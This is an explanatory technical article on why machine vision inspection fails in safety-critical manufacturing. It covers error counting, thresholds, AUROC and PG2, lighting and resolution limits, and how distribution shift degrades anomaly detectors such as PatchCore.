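# Failure modes of machine vision inspection in safety-critical manufacturing

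## What machine vision inspection is and how its errors are counted

Machine vision inspection uses cameras, controlled lighting and software to judge manufactured parts automatically. It checks solder joints on circuit boards, labels on medicine bottles, welds, castings and engine components, often at the full speed of the production line. It usually either accepts or rejects each part. Factories adopted it partly because human inspectors tire. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni et al., 2025), a comparison of inspection software by engineers at the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chip maker Intel, cites older research in which people missed up to 25% of certain defect types.

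A machine vision system makes an error called an escape when it accepts a defective part, and a false reject when it rejects a good one. An escape can let a defective part reach a customer, while a false reject wastes the good part or the time of whoever has to inspect it again.

### One part through a station

*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Ethirajulu Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a station that Bosch runs in series production in India. The station inspects fuel injector needles, the slim metal pins that open and close the flow of fuel into an engine.

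Inspection starts with a servo motor turning the needle through a full circle in steps of 20 degrees. A programmable logic controller, the kind of small industrial computer that runs most factory machinery, synchronizes the cameras with the motor. At each of the 18 stops, one camera photographs the seat, the end of the needle that forms the seal, and another photographs the shaft, so every needle yields 36 images. An LED bar 42 centimetres long lights the scene. Polished metal is hard to light because a flaw that is clear at one angle can disappear in a reflection at the next, which is the main reason for turning the needle.

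Software then prepares the images (for instance, it shrinks the shaft pictures to 224 by 224 pixels) and passes them to two neural networks. The seat network outlines each suspected flaw, assigns it to one of eight defect types and gives it a defect score, which is the network's confidence between 0 and 1. The station ignores any seat detection that scores below its threshold of 0.50. The shaft network sorts each whole image into "rotates correctly" or "rotates badly", where bad rotation is the sign of a bent or misaligned needle.

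A needle is rejected only if the detections above the threshold break a further set of rules. Bosch's engineers based these rules on the company's existing quality standards, using a calibration target to convert the tolerances from millimetres to pixels. The rules exclude marks of 8 by 8 pixels or less. On most of the lower seat they allow marks up to 28 by 28 pixels, but on the sealing line the limit is 18 by 18, and two marks there lead to rejection even if each is small. More than five allowable marks in one image also lead to rejection. For the shaft, three bad images out of 18 are enough for rejection. The final result is "OK" or "NOK" (not OK).

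Many factories add a re-inspection stage, in which a person checks only the parts that the machine has flagged. Re-inspection can therefore keep a good part from being scrapped, but a defective part that the machine accepted moves on to the next process without a person checking it.

Ethirajulu Krishnaraj and Chopade tested the station on 380 needles, 276 good and 104 defective, that were not used to train either network. With the written rules switched off, any detection in any image meant rejection, and the station rejected all 104 defective needles and 159 (57.6%) of the good ones. With the rules on, it still rejected all 104 defective needles but only 30 (10.9%) of the good ones. The networks and their outputs were identical in both runs. Most of the improvement came from the rules that set different limits for different regions and defect types, which alone reduced false rejects to 14.5%.

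In the same work, the seat network found only 37% of the flaws that human annotators had marked on single test images. That figure counts flaws in individual pictures, whereas the 104 out of 104 result counts needles. A defective needle passes the camera 18 times, and one surviving detection is enough to reject it. Repeated views also make it more likely that a good needle will be rejected. If each of 18 views independently raised a false alarm on 5% of good parts, 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60% of good parts, would trigger at least one alarm. An inspection system's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to flaws, images or parts. From here on, rates refer to parts unless the text says otherwise; in published benchmarks, one image usually stands in for one part.

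### Hand-written rules, trained classifiers and one-class detectors

The oldest inspection software consists of hand-written rules. An engineer decides what to measure and what counts as acceptable. A rule might check the number of dark pixels inside a circle, the distance between two edges, or whether a component is present where the drawing shows one. Such rules work well when the lighting can make the defect look simple, such as a dark spot on a bright surface. Anyone can trace a rejection to the measurement behind it. The rules work poorly on surfaces that vary a lot between good parts. Baitieva and colleagues describe classical methods as often too rigid for complex real-world inspection.

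A classifier trained on labelled defects learns from examples instead of relying on an engineer's measurements. People collect and label images of good and defective parts, and a neural network adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. Both networks at the Bosch station are of this type. The seat network's dataset had 2,621 annotated images of defects, and the shaft network's had 7,933 images, 454 of which showed a bad needle.

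A classifier learns the defects in its training set, but a factory also needs to detect defects that the set doesn't include. *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023) lists detecting any kind of defect, including kinds absent from training, as a basic requirement for inspection software. *Supervised Anomaly Detection for Complex Industrial Images* (2024) introduced a public dataset from Valeo that tests for this. Its images show one small electrical part, a piezoelectric element with two wires and two solder dots. The training set has 2,000 good and 1,000 defective images. The test set has 1,000 of each, and 165 of its defective images show rare defect types that are absent from the training set.

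A one-class detector is trained only on images of good parts, so it needs no examples of defects. It flags whatever differs from the good parts, and many designs do this by measuring how far each patch of a new image is from the most similar patches in the training images. Researchers often call these detectors unsupervised, but Baitieva and colleagues propose "one-class" instead, because someone has to certify that the training images show good parts.

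A one-class detector learns only from good parts, which suits a factory that makes very few bad ones. However, it does not distinguish harmful differences from harmless ones, so a stain can score as high as a crack. It also detects some defects better than others. Baitieva and colleagues separate structural defects, such as cracks, pits and surface damage, from logical defects, such as a missing component or a wire in the wrong place. A crack adds something abnormal to the image, but when a wire is missing, every remaining patch may look normal, so the software needs some model of how the whole part fits together.

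Real stations mix the approaches, as Bosch's does with hand-written rules on top of trained classifiers.

### Safety-critical parts and the other safeguards

Whether an inspection is safety-critical depends on the part, not on the camera or software. The US defence procurement clause *Critical Safety Items* (2011) covers aviation parts with any characteristic whose failure, malfunction or absence could cause loss of or serious damage to the aircraft, an unacceptable risk of injury or death, or an uncommanded engine shutdown that jeopardizes safety. An inspection is safety-critical when a missed defect can put such a part into service. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) similarly contrasts dangerous bacteria in food, which can put a consumer in hospital if missed, with a bubble in the paint, which may only disappoint one.

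Engineers who build such products do not expect inspection to catch everything, and they plan for its failures. For example, NASA's *Fracture Control Requirements for Spaceflight Hardware* (2024), which applies to crewed spaceflight, classifies a part as fracture critical if its failure from a crack could by itself lead to a catastrophe. Makers have to screen such parts for flaws by non-destructive examination, by a proof test (loading the part to show that it holds) or by process control. The standard also includes a design concept called damage tolerance. Designers assume that the part contains an undetected flaw, of a size consistent with what the screening method can miss, and they have to show by analysis or test that this flaw will not grow to failure during the service life multiplied by a safety factor. A less sensitive inspection therefore requires a part that can survive a larger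 crack. The standard also describes fail-safe design, in which a second load path carries the force after the first one breaks.

Process control, unlike inspection, reduces the number of defective parts made. Prins, in *NIST/SEMATECH Engineering Statistics Handbook Chapter 6*, distinguishes statistical process control, which compares a process today with its own past to show that it has not degraded, from inspecting enough finished product to ensure a given quality level. *Acceptance Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, argues that sampling finished lots is no substitute for adequate control of the process. The reason is partly arithmetic, as a worked example shows.

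### A million parts at 100 ppm

The *defect prevalence* is the share of inspected parts that are defective. Engineers give it in parts per million (ppm) when defects are rare. The *detection rate* is the share of defective parts that the inspection rejects, and the *false-reject rate* is the share of good parts that it rejects. Suppose a line makes 1,000,000 parts at a prevalence of 100 ppm, and the inspection station has a detection rate of 98% and a false-reject rate of 1%.

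| | Defective parts | Good parts | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station rejects | 98 | 9,999 | 10,097 |
| Station accepts | 2 | 989,901 | 989,903 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Two defective parts escape. The station has rejected 10,097 parts to catch 98, so 0.97% of its rejects are real defects, about one in 103. With *p* for prevalence, *d* for detection rate and *f* for false-reject rate, the share of rejects that are real defects is

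*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, false rejects of good parts dominate the denominator of this fraction. Raising the detection rate to 100% would lift the result only to 0.99%. At a prevalence of 1%, the same station would catch 9,800 defects and falsely reject 9,900 good parts per million inspected, so about half its rejects would be defective. To reach that share at 100 ppm, it would need a false-reject rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower. This problem is easy to miss in testing because test sets contain a far higher proportion of defects than a production line does. In the Bosch test, 27% of the needles were defective.

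The number of escapes per million parts is the prevalence in ppm times (1 − *d*), the share of defects that the camera misses. Here that is 100 × 0.02 = 2. Halving the prevalence through better process control therefore prevents as many escapes as halving the share of missed defects, without adding false rejects.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is useless here. The station in the example is right on 99.0% of parts, but a station that accepted every part without inspecting it would be right on 99.99%. *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* dismisses accuracy for this reason.

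### The threshold and AUROC

Detection rate and false-reject rate both depend on the threshold, the score above which the station rejects a part. Lowering the threshold catches more defects but also rejects more good parts. To compare detectors with a single figure that does not depend on the threshold, researchers usually use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-reject rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every defective part above every good part has an AUROC of 1.

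A factory, however, has to run at one threshold, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that a usable threshold exists. Suppose 95 of 100 defective parts score higher than every good part, and the other five have faint defects, with scores spread evenly among those of the good parts. The AUROC is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, which most papers would present as a strong result. To detect 98% of the defective parts, the factory has to lower the threshold until it catches three of the five faint defects. The third of five evenly spread scores is in the middle of the good parts' scores, so the factory would reject about half of its good production. The faint defects lower the AUROC only slightly because they make up 5% of the average, but they determine how many good parts the factory rejects at 98% detection.

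In *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, Deng (2026) set thresholds from good parts alone, as a factory might. Each threshold was the ninth-highest score among 150 good images, which gives 95% confidence that at most 10% of good parts will exceed it. One detector with an AUROC of 0.974 on an industrial dataset rejected 6.8% of new good images at its threshold and caught 70.7% of small point defects. When Deng repeated the experiment with three random splits of the good images, the AUROC varied by about 0.006, while the detection rate ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

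The comparison is not quite fair, because the AUROC covered every defect type and the detection rate covered only the 33 point defects. A second dataset, of magnetic tiles, has no such mismatch. On that dataset, a detector with an AUROC of 0.743 caught 37.2% of 392 defect images while rejecting 7.3% of good ones. The tiles show that a reader cannot work out the detection rate from the AUROC. Their AUROC was mediocre, though, and only the first dataset shows how badly a high one can mislead.

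With Deng's method, claiming a lower false-reject rate requires more good images. If more than a share *α* of good parts scored above some threshold, the chance that *m* independent good images would all score at or below it is less than (1 − *α*)^*m*. Claiming with 95% confidence that the false-reject rate is at most *α* requires this bound to be 0.05 or less, which takes 299 good images for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The 0.01% rate required in the 100 ppm example would take about 30,000. These figures assume that future parts look like the ones in the sample.

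### PG2

Industry uses a more specific measure than AUROC called PG2, short for "presorted good at 2%", which is the share of good parts that pass when the threshold lets 2% of defective parts through. This roughly matches a factory's priorities, which are to limit the defective parts that pass and then to keep as many good parts as possible. Baitieva and colleagues report PG2 and AUROC for eight detectors on eight public datasets, and the two measures give very different results. On images of pills, PatchCore, a widely used one-class detector, reached an AUROC of 93.2% but a PG2 of 45.0%, which means it would reject more than half of the good pills when set to catch 98% of the defective ones.

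AUROC can rank the worse of two detectors higher. On the Valeo piezo part, Baitieva and colleagues trained two classifiers on all 1,000 defective training images. One had an AUROC of 89.0% and a PG2 of 12.5%. The other had a slightly lower AUROC of 88.6% but a PG2 of 21.3%, so it would pass about 70% more good parts.

Requiring zero escapes increases false alarms further. In a test on circuit boards, *Composite Score for Anomaly Detection in Imbalanced Real-World Industrial Dataset* (2022) required a threshold that missed no defective boards. For some of the classifiers, only a threshold of zero met this condition, and at that threshold they flagged every board.

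The station in the 100 ppm example, with 98% detection and 1% false rejects, has a PG2 of 99%. In the main comparison by Baitieva and colleagues, the best PG2 for any detector on any dataset was 82.8%, which would mean about 172,000 false rejects in the same million parts instead of 9,999. Those were general-purpose detectors working on images of 256 by 256 pixels, and a station built for a single part can do better. Bosch's station caught every defective needle in its test and passed 89.1% of the good ones. If ordinary production resembles the 276 good needles in that test, the station would still reject about 109,000 good parts in a million.

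## Lighting, optics and image resolution

Many defects barely change the image because the light falls at the wrong angle, the surface is out of focus, or each pixel covers too large an area. If a defect leaves no trace in the image, the system cannot tell the defective part from a good one, even with a better model or a lower threshold.

### Lighting and reflections

Inspection engineers choose mainly between three lighting arrangements. In bright-field lighting, a flat surface reflects the light straight into the lens, so it looks bright, and a chip or pit that scatters the light looks dark. In dark-field lighting, the light arrives at a shallow angle and a flat surface reflects it away from the camera, so only edges and bumps look bright. Backlighting comes from behind the part and suits transparent materials, but *Dual-Modal Illumination System for Defect Detection of Aircraft Glass Canopies*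 notes that it brings out internal defects better than surface ones.

The choice of lighting can decide whether a crack appears in the image at all. Gebauer, Šofer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Vision-Based Fatigue Crack Propagation System*, photographed a crack growing from a notch in train-wheel steel as a test rig repeatedly loaded the sample. In ordinary room light, the crack was unnoticeable even to the human eye. Dark-field lighting is good at showing edges and damage on metal, but here it left the area around the crack completely dark. A flat ring light showed the crack faintly, with too little contrast for software to detect it reliably. A strobed high-power spotlight made the crack stand out brightly against a dark background. The team tested only one steel and one kind of crack, so the same light may not be best for other parts. The results suggest that engineers need real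 examples of a defect when they choose the lighting.

A part with several kinds of defect may need several kinds of light. *ISP-AD* (Krassnig and Gruber, 2025) presents images from a production line that screen-prints decorative car parts. The inspection system needed three kinds of light because most scratches and dents in the transparent top layer appeared only in bright field, while dark field captured the printing errors and light shining through the part revealed pinholes. With the dark-field camera alone, most of the scratched parts would have escaped detection, whatever the software. *A machine vision based defect detection method for coated carbide CNC inserts* describes the same problem on cutting tools, where chips show up in bright field and slightly raised defects in dark field. It uses a ring light that shines from several angles during a single exposure.

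Shiny metal adds glare. A pixel in a glare spot is already at its maximum value, so a scratch there can't make it brighter, and *Photometric-Stereo-Based Defect Detection System for Metal Parts* describes overexposed areas hiding defects in this way. Glare can also cause false rejects. *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* (2025), a dissertation that includes an inspection cell for aero-engine blades, reports that reflections can hide defects or look like them. Its cell puts each blade inside a tent of diffusing material, with the lamps outside. Enclosures also keep out daylight. In *Improving Industrial Quality Control*, a test on painted heating appliances without an enclosure, stray light lowered the contrast so much that a scratch was hard to locate until image processing restored the contrast.

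### Focus, motion and hidden surfaces

A lens gives a sharp image only over a limited range of distances, its depth of field, and a curved part can extend beyond that range. The blade cell therefore divides the blade's surface into regions, and a robot arm holds the blade in 24 positions, each with a different region in focus. Software masks out the blurred remainder of each picture. If the blade sits slightly wrong in the gripper, the region moves out of focus or partly out of the mask, so the cell uses custom gripper fingers with a slot that holds the base of the blade in the same place every time.

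Moving parts are also a problem because the camera must collect enough light in a short time. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a paper on camera simulation, describes three ways to brighten a picture with camera settings, each with a drawback. A longer exposure adds motion blur, higher sensor sensitivity adds noise, and a wider lens opening reduces the depth of field.

Motion blur equals the part's speed multiplied by the exposure time. At 500 mm/s and an exposure of 1 ms, the part moves 0.5 mm. A crack 0.1 mm wide lying across the direction of travel is then imaged onto any one point on the sensor for only a fifth of the exposure, so it loses about four fifths of its contrast. A crack lying along the direction of travel keeps most of its contrast, so the same station can detect one and miss the other. Gebauer and colleagues avoided blur with an exposure of 0.1 ms, which would cut the movement in this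 example to 0.05 mm. They could use such a short exposure only because their strobe was so bright.

Some defects can't be detected with any camera setting. A camera can't photograph the underside of a part resting on a table or the inside of a closed hole, and ordinary cameras can't record a void or crack beneath the surface of an opaque part. For subsurface defects, the dissertation by Gebauer and colleagues lists ultrasound, X-rays and thermography. Ultrasound sends a pulse into the material and records the echo from the defect, while thermography looks for irregular heat patterns. A factory that relies on cameras alone will detect essentially none of these defects, and a test set made only of surface defects won't reveal the problem.

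### What more views and lights gain

One angle or light can hide a defect that another reveals, so an obvious remedy is to take more pictures. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (Cao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this helps. Its dataset, M2AD, covers 999 objects in ten categories, including metal motors, clay teapots and plastic tubes. The team damaged some of the objects on purpose. A turntable rotated each object in 30-degree steps. At each of the 12 positions, a camera photographed it under ten combinations of four bar lights and a ring light, for a total of 120 images per object.

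The team then checked how often a defect was detectable in a single image. They trained networks on parts of the dataset and counted a defect as detectable if a network marked roughly the right area with a confidence of at least 0.5. Only about 75% of the images labelled defective met this standard. A person might still see some of the defects that the networks missed in the other 25%.

Dinomaly, the best of five one-class detectors, has an AUROC of 99.6% on MVTec AD, the public benchmark that most research in the field uses. On single M2AD images it reached 81.3%. Averaging its scores over all 120 images of an object gave an AUROC of 90.0% for whole objects. All five detectors gained between 9 and 18 points from averaging. The true gain is probably larger, because the single-image test left out images with undetectable defects and the averages included them.

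Adding images soon stopped helping, however. One detector, RD++, lost 0.9 points when the number of images per object rose from 48 to 72. Cao and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which adds noise from poorly lit images. If a defect raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9 but shows in only 10 of 120 images, the average rises only to 0.26, and ordinary differences between good parts could hide that increase. Rejecting a part if any image exceeds the threshold would keep the defect's full score but multiply false alarms, as in the earlier example of 18 views. At the same 5% false-alarm rate per image, 120 images would flag 99.8% of good parts. Taking more images therefore helps only with a good rule for combining them, such as the limits for each region that Bosch's station applies.

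### Resolution

When a camera 2,448 pixels wide views an area 500 mm wide, each pixel covers about 0.2 mm, so a crack 0.1 mm wide covers about half a pixel. If the crack is black and the surface is bright, that pixel will be about half as bright as its neighbours, which software may still detect in a clean image.

Many detectors, however, accept images of only 256 by 256 pixels, and shrinking the picture to that size loses most of the benefit of an expensive camera. Each pixel then covers about 2 mm, and the crack takes up 5% of its width. If the software shrinks the picture by averaging, the crack darkens the pixel by about 5%, and ordinary surface texture can easily cause larger changes. If the software instead keeps roughly one pixel in ten, an upright crack has about one chance in ten of being in a column it keeps.

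Putting three pixels across the same crack requires each pixel to cover no more than 0.033 mm. The 2,448-pixel camera can then view a strip only 82 mm wide, so covering the full 500 mm takes seven cameras or seven pictures side by side. Large parts produce very large images. Krassnig and Gruber inspect areas of up to a square metre, at a finest scale of about 0.075 mm per pixel. A full square metre at that scale would be about 178 million pixels.

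Instead of shrinking the image, an inspection system can cut it into tiles and run the detector on each tile at full resolution. *From Full Boards to Tiny Defects* (Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on two public sets of circuit-board photographs, using a detector trained on tiles of 640 by 640 pixels. When given whole boards shrunk to 640 pixels, the detector found none of the smallest defects (13 in one dataset and 18 in the other). When given tiles, it found 6 of the 13 and all 18.

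The comparison favours tiles, though, because the detector had trained on them. On the first dataset, the team also trained and tested the same network on shrunken boards. It scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.697, against 0.722 for the best tile method. mAP measures how well a detector finds and labels defects, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest defects made up only 13 of the 267 in that test, so they had little effect on the average.

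The network trained on shrunken boards performed far worse when the scale changed. Its score fell from 0.697 to 0.014 on full-resolution tiles, where the same defects looked several times larger. A factory could cause a similar failure by changing a lens or the crop size without retraining the network.

Tiling also makes defects near tile edges harder to detect. On the first dataset, the detector found 83% of defects well inside a tile but only 26% of those within 16 pixels of an edge. Overlapping neighbouring tiles by 128 pixels raised detection near the edges to 70%. Processing a board with overlapping tiles took 446 milliseconds, compared with 94 for a single shrunken image.

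*Towards High-Resolution Industrial Image Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Xu and Zhou, 2025) describes two further problems for one-class detectors. At full resolution, the fine grain of good metal becomes visible, and a detector that was not trained on that exact grain flags it. A large defect spreads over several tiles, and the detector may mark only pieces of it or miss it. The paper's method runs a detector on both the shrunken image and the tiles and keeps the higher score at each pixel. To limit false rejects, it also blends information from several resolutions before scoring the tiles.

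### The Valeo and Intel benchmark

The benchmark by Baitieva and colleagues, cited earlier, also tested how image size affects detection. It covers nine datasets, six with defects from real-world settings and three with defects made in a laboratory. One dataset, containing images of aero-engine blades, is used only to test the effect of changes in lighting, background and camera angle. The benchmark compares eleven methods: eight one-class detectors, two that also train on defects, and one that can learn from unlabelled images. Baitieva and colleagues fixed the length of training in advance because many papers stop training when the test-set score is highest, which inflates the result.

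The image-size experiment tested the eight one-class detectors at 128, 256 and 512 pixels on three of the datasets, with 12 product types in all. The table gives the averages in percent.

| Detector | AUROC at 128 | AUROC at 256 | AUROC at 512 | PG2 at 128 | PG2 at 256 | PG2 at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 88.3 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 33.4 | 40.9 | 60.0 |
| CSFlow | 81.6 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 21.8 | 37.1 | 44.0 |
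| GLASS | 77.4 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 20.6 | 28.8 | 37.1 |
| SimpleNet | 76.8 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 33.1 |
| MMR | 81.7 | 91.2 | 88.9 | 19.8 | 44.4 | 37.2 |
| MSFlow | 81.2 | 87.9 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 38.4 | 40.2 |
| RD4AD | 87.2 | 90.7 | 82.5 | 35.0 | 44.7 | 41.3 |
| DRAEM | 80.5 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 15.9 |

PatchCore's AUROC rose by only 5.8 points between the smallest and the largest images, but its PG2, the share of good parts accepted when 98% of defective parts are detected, nearly doubled. At that detection rate, it would reject 40% of good parts instead of 67%. RD4AD's AUROC was lower at 512 pixels than at 128, and DRAEM's PG2 fell by about 11 points.

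Baitieva and colleagues attribute the differences to which layers of the underlying network each method uses, and to the size of the image patch that influences each value in those layers. Because that patch has a fixed size in pixels, doubling the resolution halves the width of the real surface it covers, which brings out fine scratches but leaves less context for judging large flaws. In tests by Cao and colleagues, doubling the image width raised one detector's AUROC for whole objects from 84.3% to 90.2% but RD++'s only from 89.4% to 89.7%, while memory use grew about fourfold for some network designs and sixteenfold for others. A factory that buys a sharper camera therefore has to retest its detector at the new resolution.

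Some software also discards the edges of the image. A common recipe, which *RobustART* (2021) uses to test general image classifiers, shrinks the picture to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224 by 224, losing 16 pixels on each side, or 23% of the area. In the 500 mm example, the detector would receive nothing from a 31 mm border. If small defects were spread evenly over the image, the detector could find at most about 77% of them.

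Cropping can raise scores on common benchmarks because it removes border areas that would have caused false alarms. On a real part, however, cropping can hide defects near the edge, so Baitieva and colleagues switched it off for every method.

### Silent faults in the image path

Several pieces of software process an image between the sensor and the detector, and a fault in any of them can change the image without an error message. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (Muthu, 2026), a white paper by an engineer at the industrial-computer maker Advantech, lists exposure drift, mismatched colour conversion, hidden resizing and dropped frames as typical causes of intermittent false rejects. It reports no experiments of its own, but it cites a test by Cidon and colleagues in which 14 to 17% of images received different classifications on different mobile device models, partly because the devices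 compressed and processed the images differently.

In controlled tests, changes in how images were prepared lowered the accuracy of general image classifiers. In *ML-EXray* (2021), swapping the red and blue colour channels cut accuracy by 7 to 19%. Accuracy also fell when images were rotated, or when the resizing function or pixel scale differed from the one used in training. *SysNoise* (2023) found that replacing only the program that decodes the image file also lowers accuracy, and that two software packages can implement the same resizing method differently. These networks sort everyday photographs, so the percentages may not carry over to a factory. Inspection may be more sensitive because the defects are often only a few pixels wide.

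AUROC can understate the effect of exposure faults. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested a one-class detector on images of the same objects in different lighting. Overexposure changed the AUROC by only about a point, while another lighting change lowered it by 1.7 or 5.1 points, depending on the version of the model. These differences are noisy because they come from one training run and as few as four good images per comparison. More importantly, each AUROC compared good and defective parts photographed in the same light. If overexposure raised every part's score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold set in normal light would reject more good parts.

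A dropped frame can cause an escape. Bosch's station rejects a needle if at least three shaft images look bad. If exactly three do and the computer loses one of them, the needle passes unless the software checks that all 18 images arrived. Muthu recommends counting dropped frames, logging the time of each image and saving raw images along with the camera settings. He also recommends a parity test, in which engineers run the same raw image through the training and station preprocessing code and compare the results.

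## How changed conditions break a trained detector

Engineers train a detector on images from one period of production and usually approve it using images from the same period. Later, the lamps age, someone bumps a camera bracket, or a new supplier delivers castings with a shinier surface. Researchers use the term *distribution shift* for any difference between the training images and the images the detector processes in use.

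### What can change

Covariate shift occurs when the images change but the quality of the parts does not, as when a lamp dims, a camera moves or a supplier changes a harmless surface finish. A one-class detector mostly rejects more good parts, because they no longer look like its training images. It can also miss more defects, because dimmer light or a slight blur lowers a crack's contrast and therefore its score. A classifier trained on labelled defects can reject good parts or pass defective ones, since the changed images may fall on either side of its learned boundary.

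The definition of a defect can change while the images stay the same (concept shift). Bosch's station allows a single mark of up to 18 by 18 pixels on the sealing line of an injector needle. If the engine maker tightened that limit to 12 pixels, a needle with a 15-pixel mark would pass inspection until someone edited the rule. A looser limit would cause false rejects. Bosch would only need to change one number in its written rule, but a classifier that learned the old limit from labelled pictures would need new labels.

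Defect prevalence can also change (label shift). More defective parts mean more escapes even if the detection rate stays the same, and often it doesn't. Suppose that, of the 100 defective parts per million in the earlier example, 90 have scratches and 10 have pits, and the station catches all the scratched parts but only eight of the pitted ones. The detection rate is 98%, and two parts escape. If a worn mould raises the number of pitted parts to 100 per million, the station catches 170 of 190 defective parts and 20 escape. The detection rate has dropped to 89%, although neither the camera nor the software has changed. Total rejects rise only from 10,097 to about 10,168, so a factory that monitors its reject count would probably miss the problem.

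Most research on shift concerns changed images and one-class detectors.

### How PatchCore scores a part

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, the one-class detector that did best at high resolution in the Valeo and Intel benchmark. PatchCore is simple enough to work through by hand, and it reached an AUROC of up to 99.6% on MVTec AD.

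PatchCore uses a neural network that other researchers trained to sort everyday photographs, without adjusting it to the factory's parts. The network divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 784 patches and describes each patch with a long list of numbers, called features. PatchCore takes these features from the network's middle layers, because those from the last layers are too closely tailored to sorting everyday objects and lose information about where things are in the picture. It also averages each patch's features with those of neighbouring patches, so that a small displacement of the part matters less.

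During training, PatchCore stores the patch descriptions from all the good images in a memory. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), 200 to 300 images yield about 200,000 descriptions, too many to search quickly. PatchCore therefore keeps only a subset. It repeatedly picks the patch farthest from all those already picked, which preserves rare but good patches that a random sample would often lose.

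To inspect a new part, PatchCore finds the distance from each of its patches to the closest patch in the memory. The part's score is the largest of these distances:

*s* = max over patches *p* of ( min over stored patches *m* of ‖*p* − *m*‖ ).

One strange patch is therefore enough to give the whole part a high score. The original version also raises the score when the closest stored patch is itself unusual. A factory then has to choose a threshold, for example from the scores of good parts kept out of the memory, as Deng did.

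A patch may match a stored patch from anywhere on the part. This helps when the camera moves a little, but a normal-looking feature in the wrong place can also match and go undetected. More importantly, the distance measures how much a patch differs from good patches, not why it differs. The repair in *ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026), described below, starts from this limitation.

### A lighting change in numbers

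Suppose the network describes each patch with only two numbers, one that rises with brightness and one with roughness. The memory holds two good patches, (10, 1) and (12, 1), and the threshold is 1.5. A new lamp then adds 4 to the first number of every patch. The table lists the patch that sets each part's score.

| Part | Patch, old lamp | Score | Patch, new lamp | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, slightly rough | (12, 2) | 1.0 | (16, 2) | 4.1 |
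| Good, slightly shiny | (13, 1) | 1.0 | (17, 1) | 5.0 |
| Faint scratch | (12, 3) | 2.0 | (16, 3) | 4.5 |
| Deep scratch | (12, 5) | 4.0 | (16, 5) | 5.7 |
| Dark pit | (8, 1) | 2.0 | (16, 1) | 4.0 |

Under the old lamp, the threshold of 1.5 separates good from defective parts perfectly. Under the new lamp, every part scores above 1.5, so the station rejects them all. To restart the line, an engineer might raise the threshold to 5.2 so that both good parts pass. The station still rejects the deep scratch, but it now passes the faint scratch and the pit. Any threshold that passes the shiny good part would also miss these two defects, because they score lower than it does. The new lamp has reduced the AUROC from 1 to 0.5.

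The scores rise unevenly because distances in different directions do not simply add up. Two units of roughness add 2 to the score of a patch that otherwise matches the memory, but less than 0.5 to the score of a patch already 4 units away. The pit's own patch moved from (8, 1) to (12, 1), which exactly matches a stored good patch, so it scores 0 and the part's score now comes from the ordinary metal around the pit.

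The engineer has to rebuild the memory from good parts under the new lamp. The memory would then store (14, 1) and (16, 1), and every score would return to its old value. A higher threshold would have fully fixed the detector if the lamp had added the same amount to every score, but it did not.

Real detectors show both effects. *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that shift raises PatchCore's scores overall but by different amounts for different patches. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (Cao, Zhu and Pang, 2023) suggests that some anomalies score low under shift because they resemble the background or style of the training images, much like the pit. Muhamath tested a detector similar to PatchCore on pictures of bottles and set the threshold to reject 5% of good ones. After he added noise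 to the pictures of both good and defective bottles, the detector rejected all the good ones and its AUROC fell from 100% to 72.6%, so a new threshold could not have restored the original performance.

### The Valeo and Intel drift experiment

Baitieva and colleagues measured how much worse eight one-class detectors perform when conditions change. They trained the detectors on clean images of the same 12 product types as in their image-size experiment, then applied one or two random disturbances to each test image. The disturbances affected camera quality (blur or noise), lighting (shadows, or changes of up to 50% in brightness, contrast and colour saturation) or camera position (a rotation of up to 5 degrees, a crop or a change of perspective). The table gives the results in percent, averaged over three random repetitions.

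| Detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, disturbed | PG2, clean | PG2, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 40.9 | 14.2 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 44.4 | 17.3 |
| RD4AD | 90.7 | 48.6 | 44.7 | 2.0 |
| CSFlow | 87.9 | 59.4 | 37.1 | 3.6 |
| MSFlow | 87.9 | 53.6 | 38.4 | 5.2 |
| GLASS | 86.3 | 55.9 | 28.8 | 5.8 |
| SimpleNet | 80.7 | 56.5 | 31.4 | 3.4 |
| DRAEM | 77.6 | 52.4 | 28.2 | 3.4 |

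When conditions changed, RD4AD fell from nearly the best detector to chance level. Its PG2 was 2%, so a threshold that passes 2% of defective parts also passes only 2% of good ones. PatchCore kept the highest AUROC, but catching 98% of defective parts would require rejecting 86% of good parts, up from 59%.

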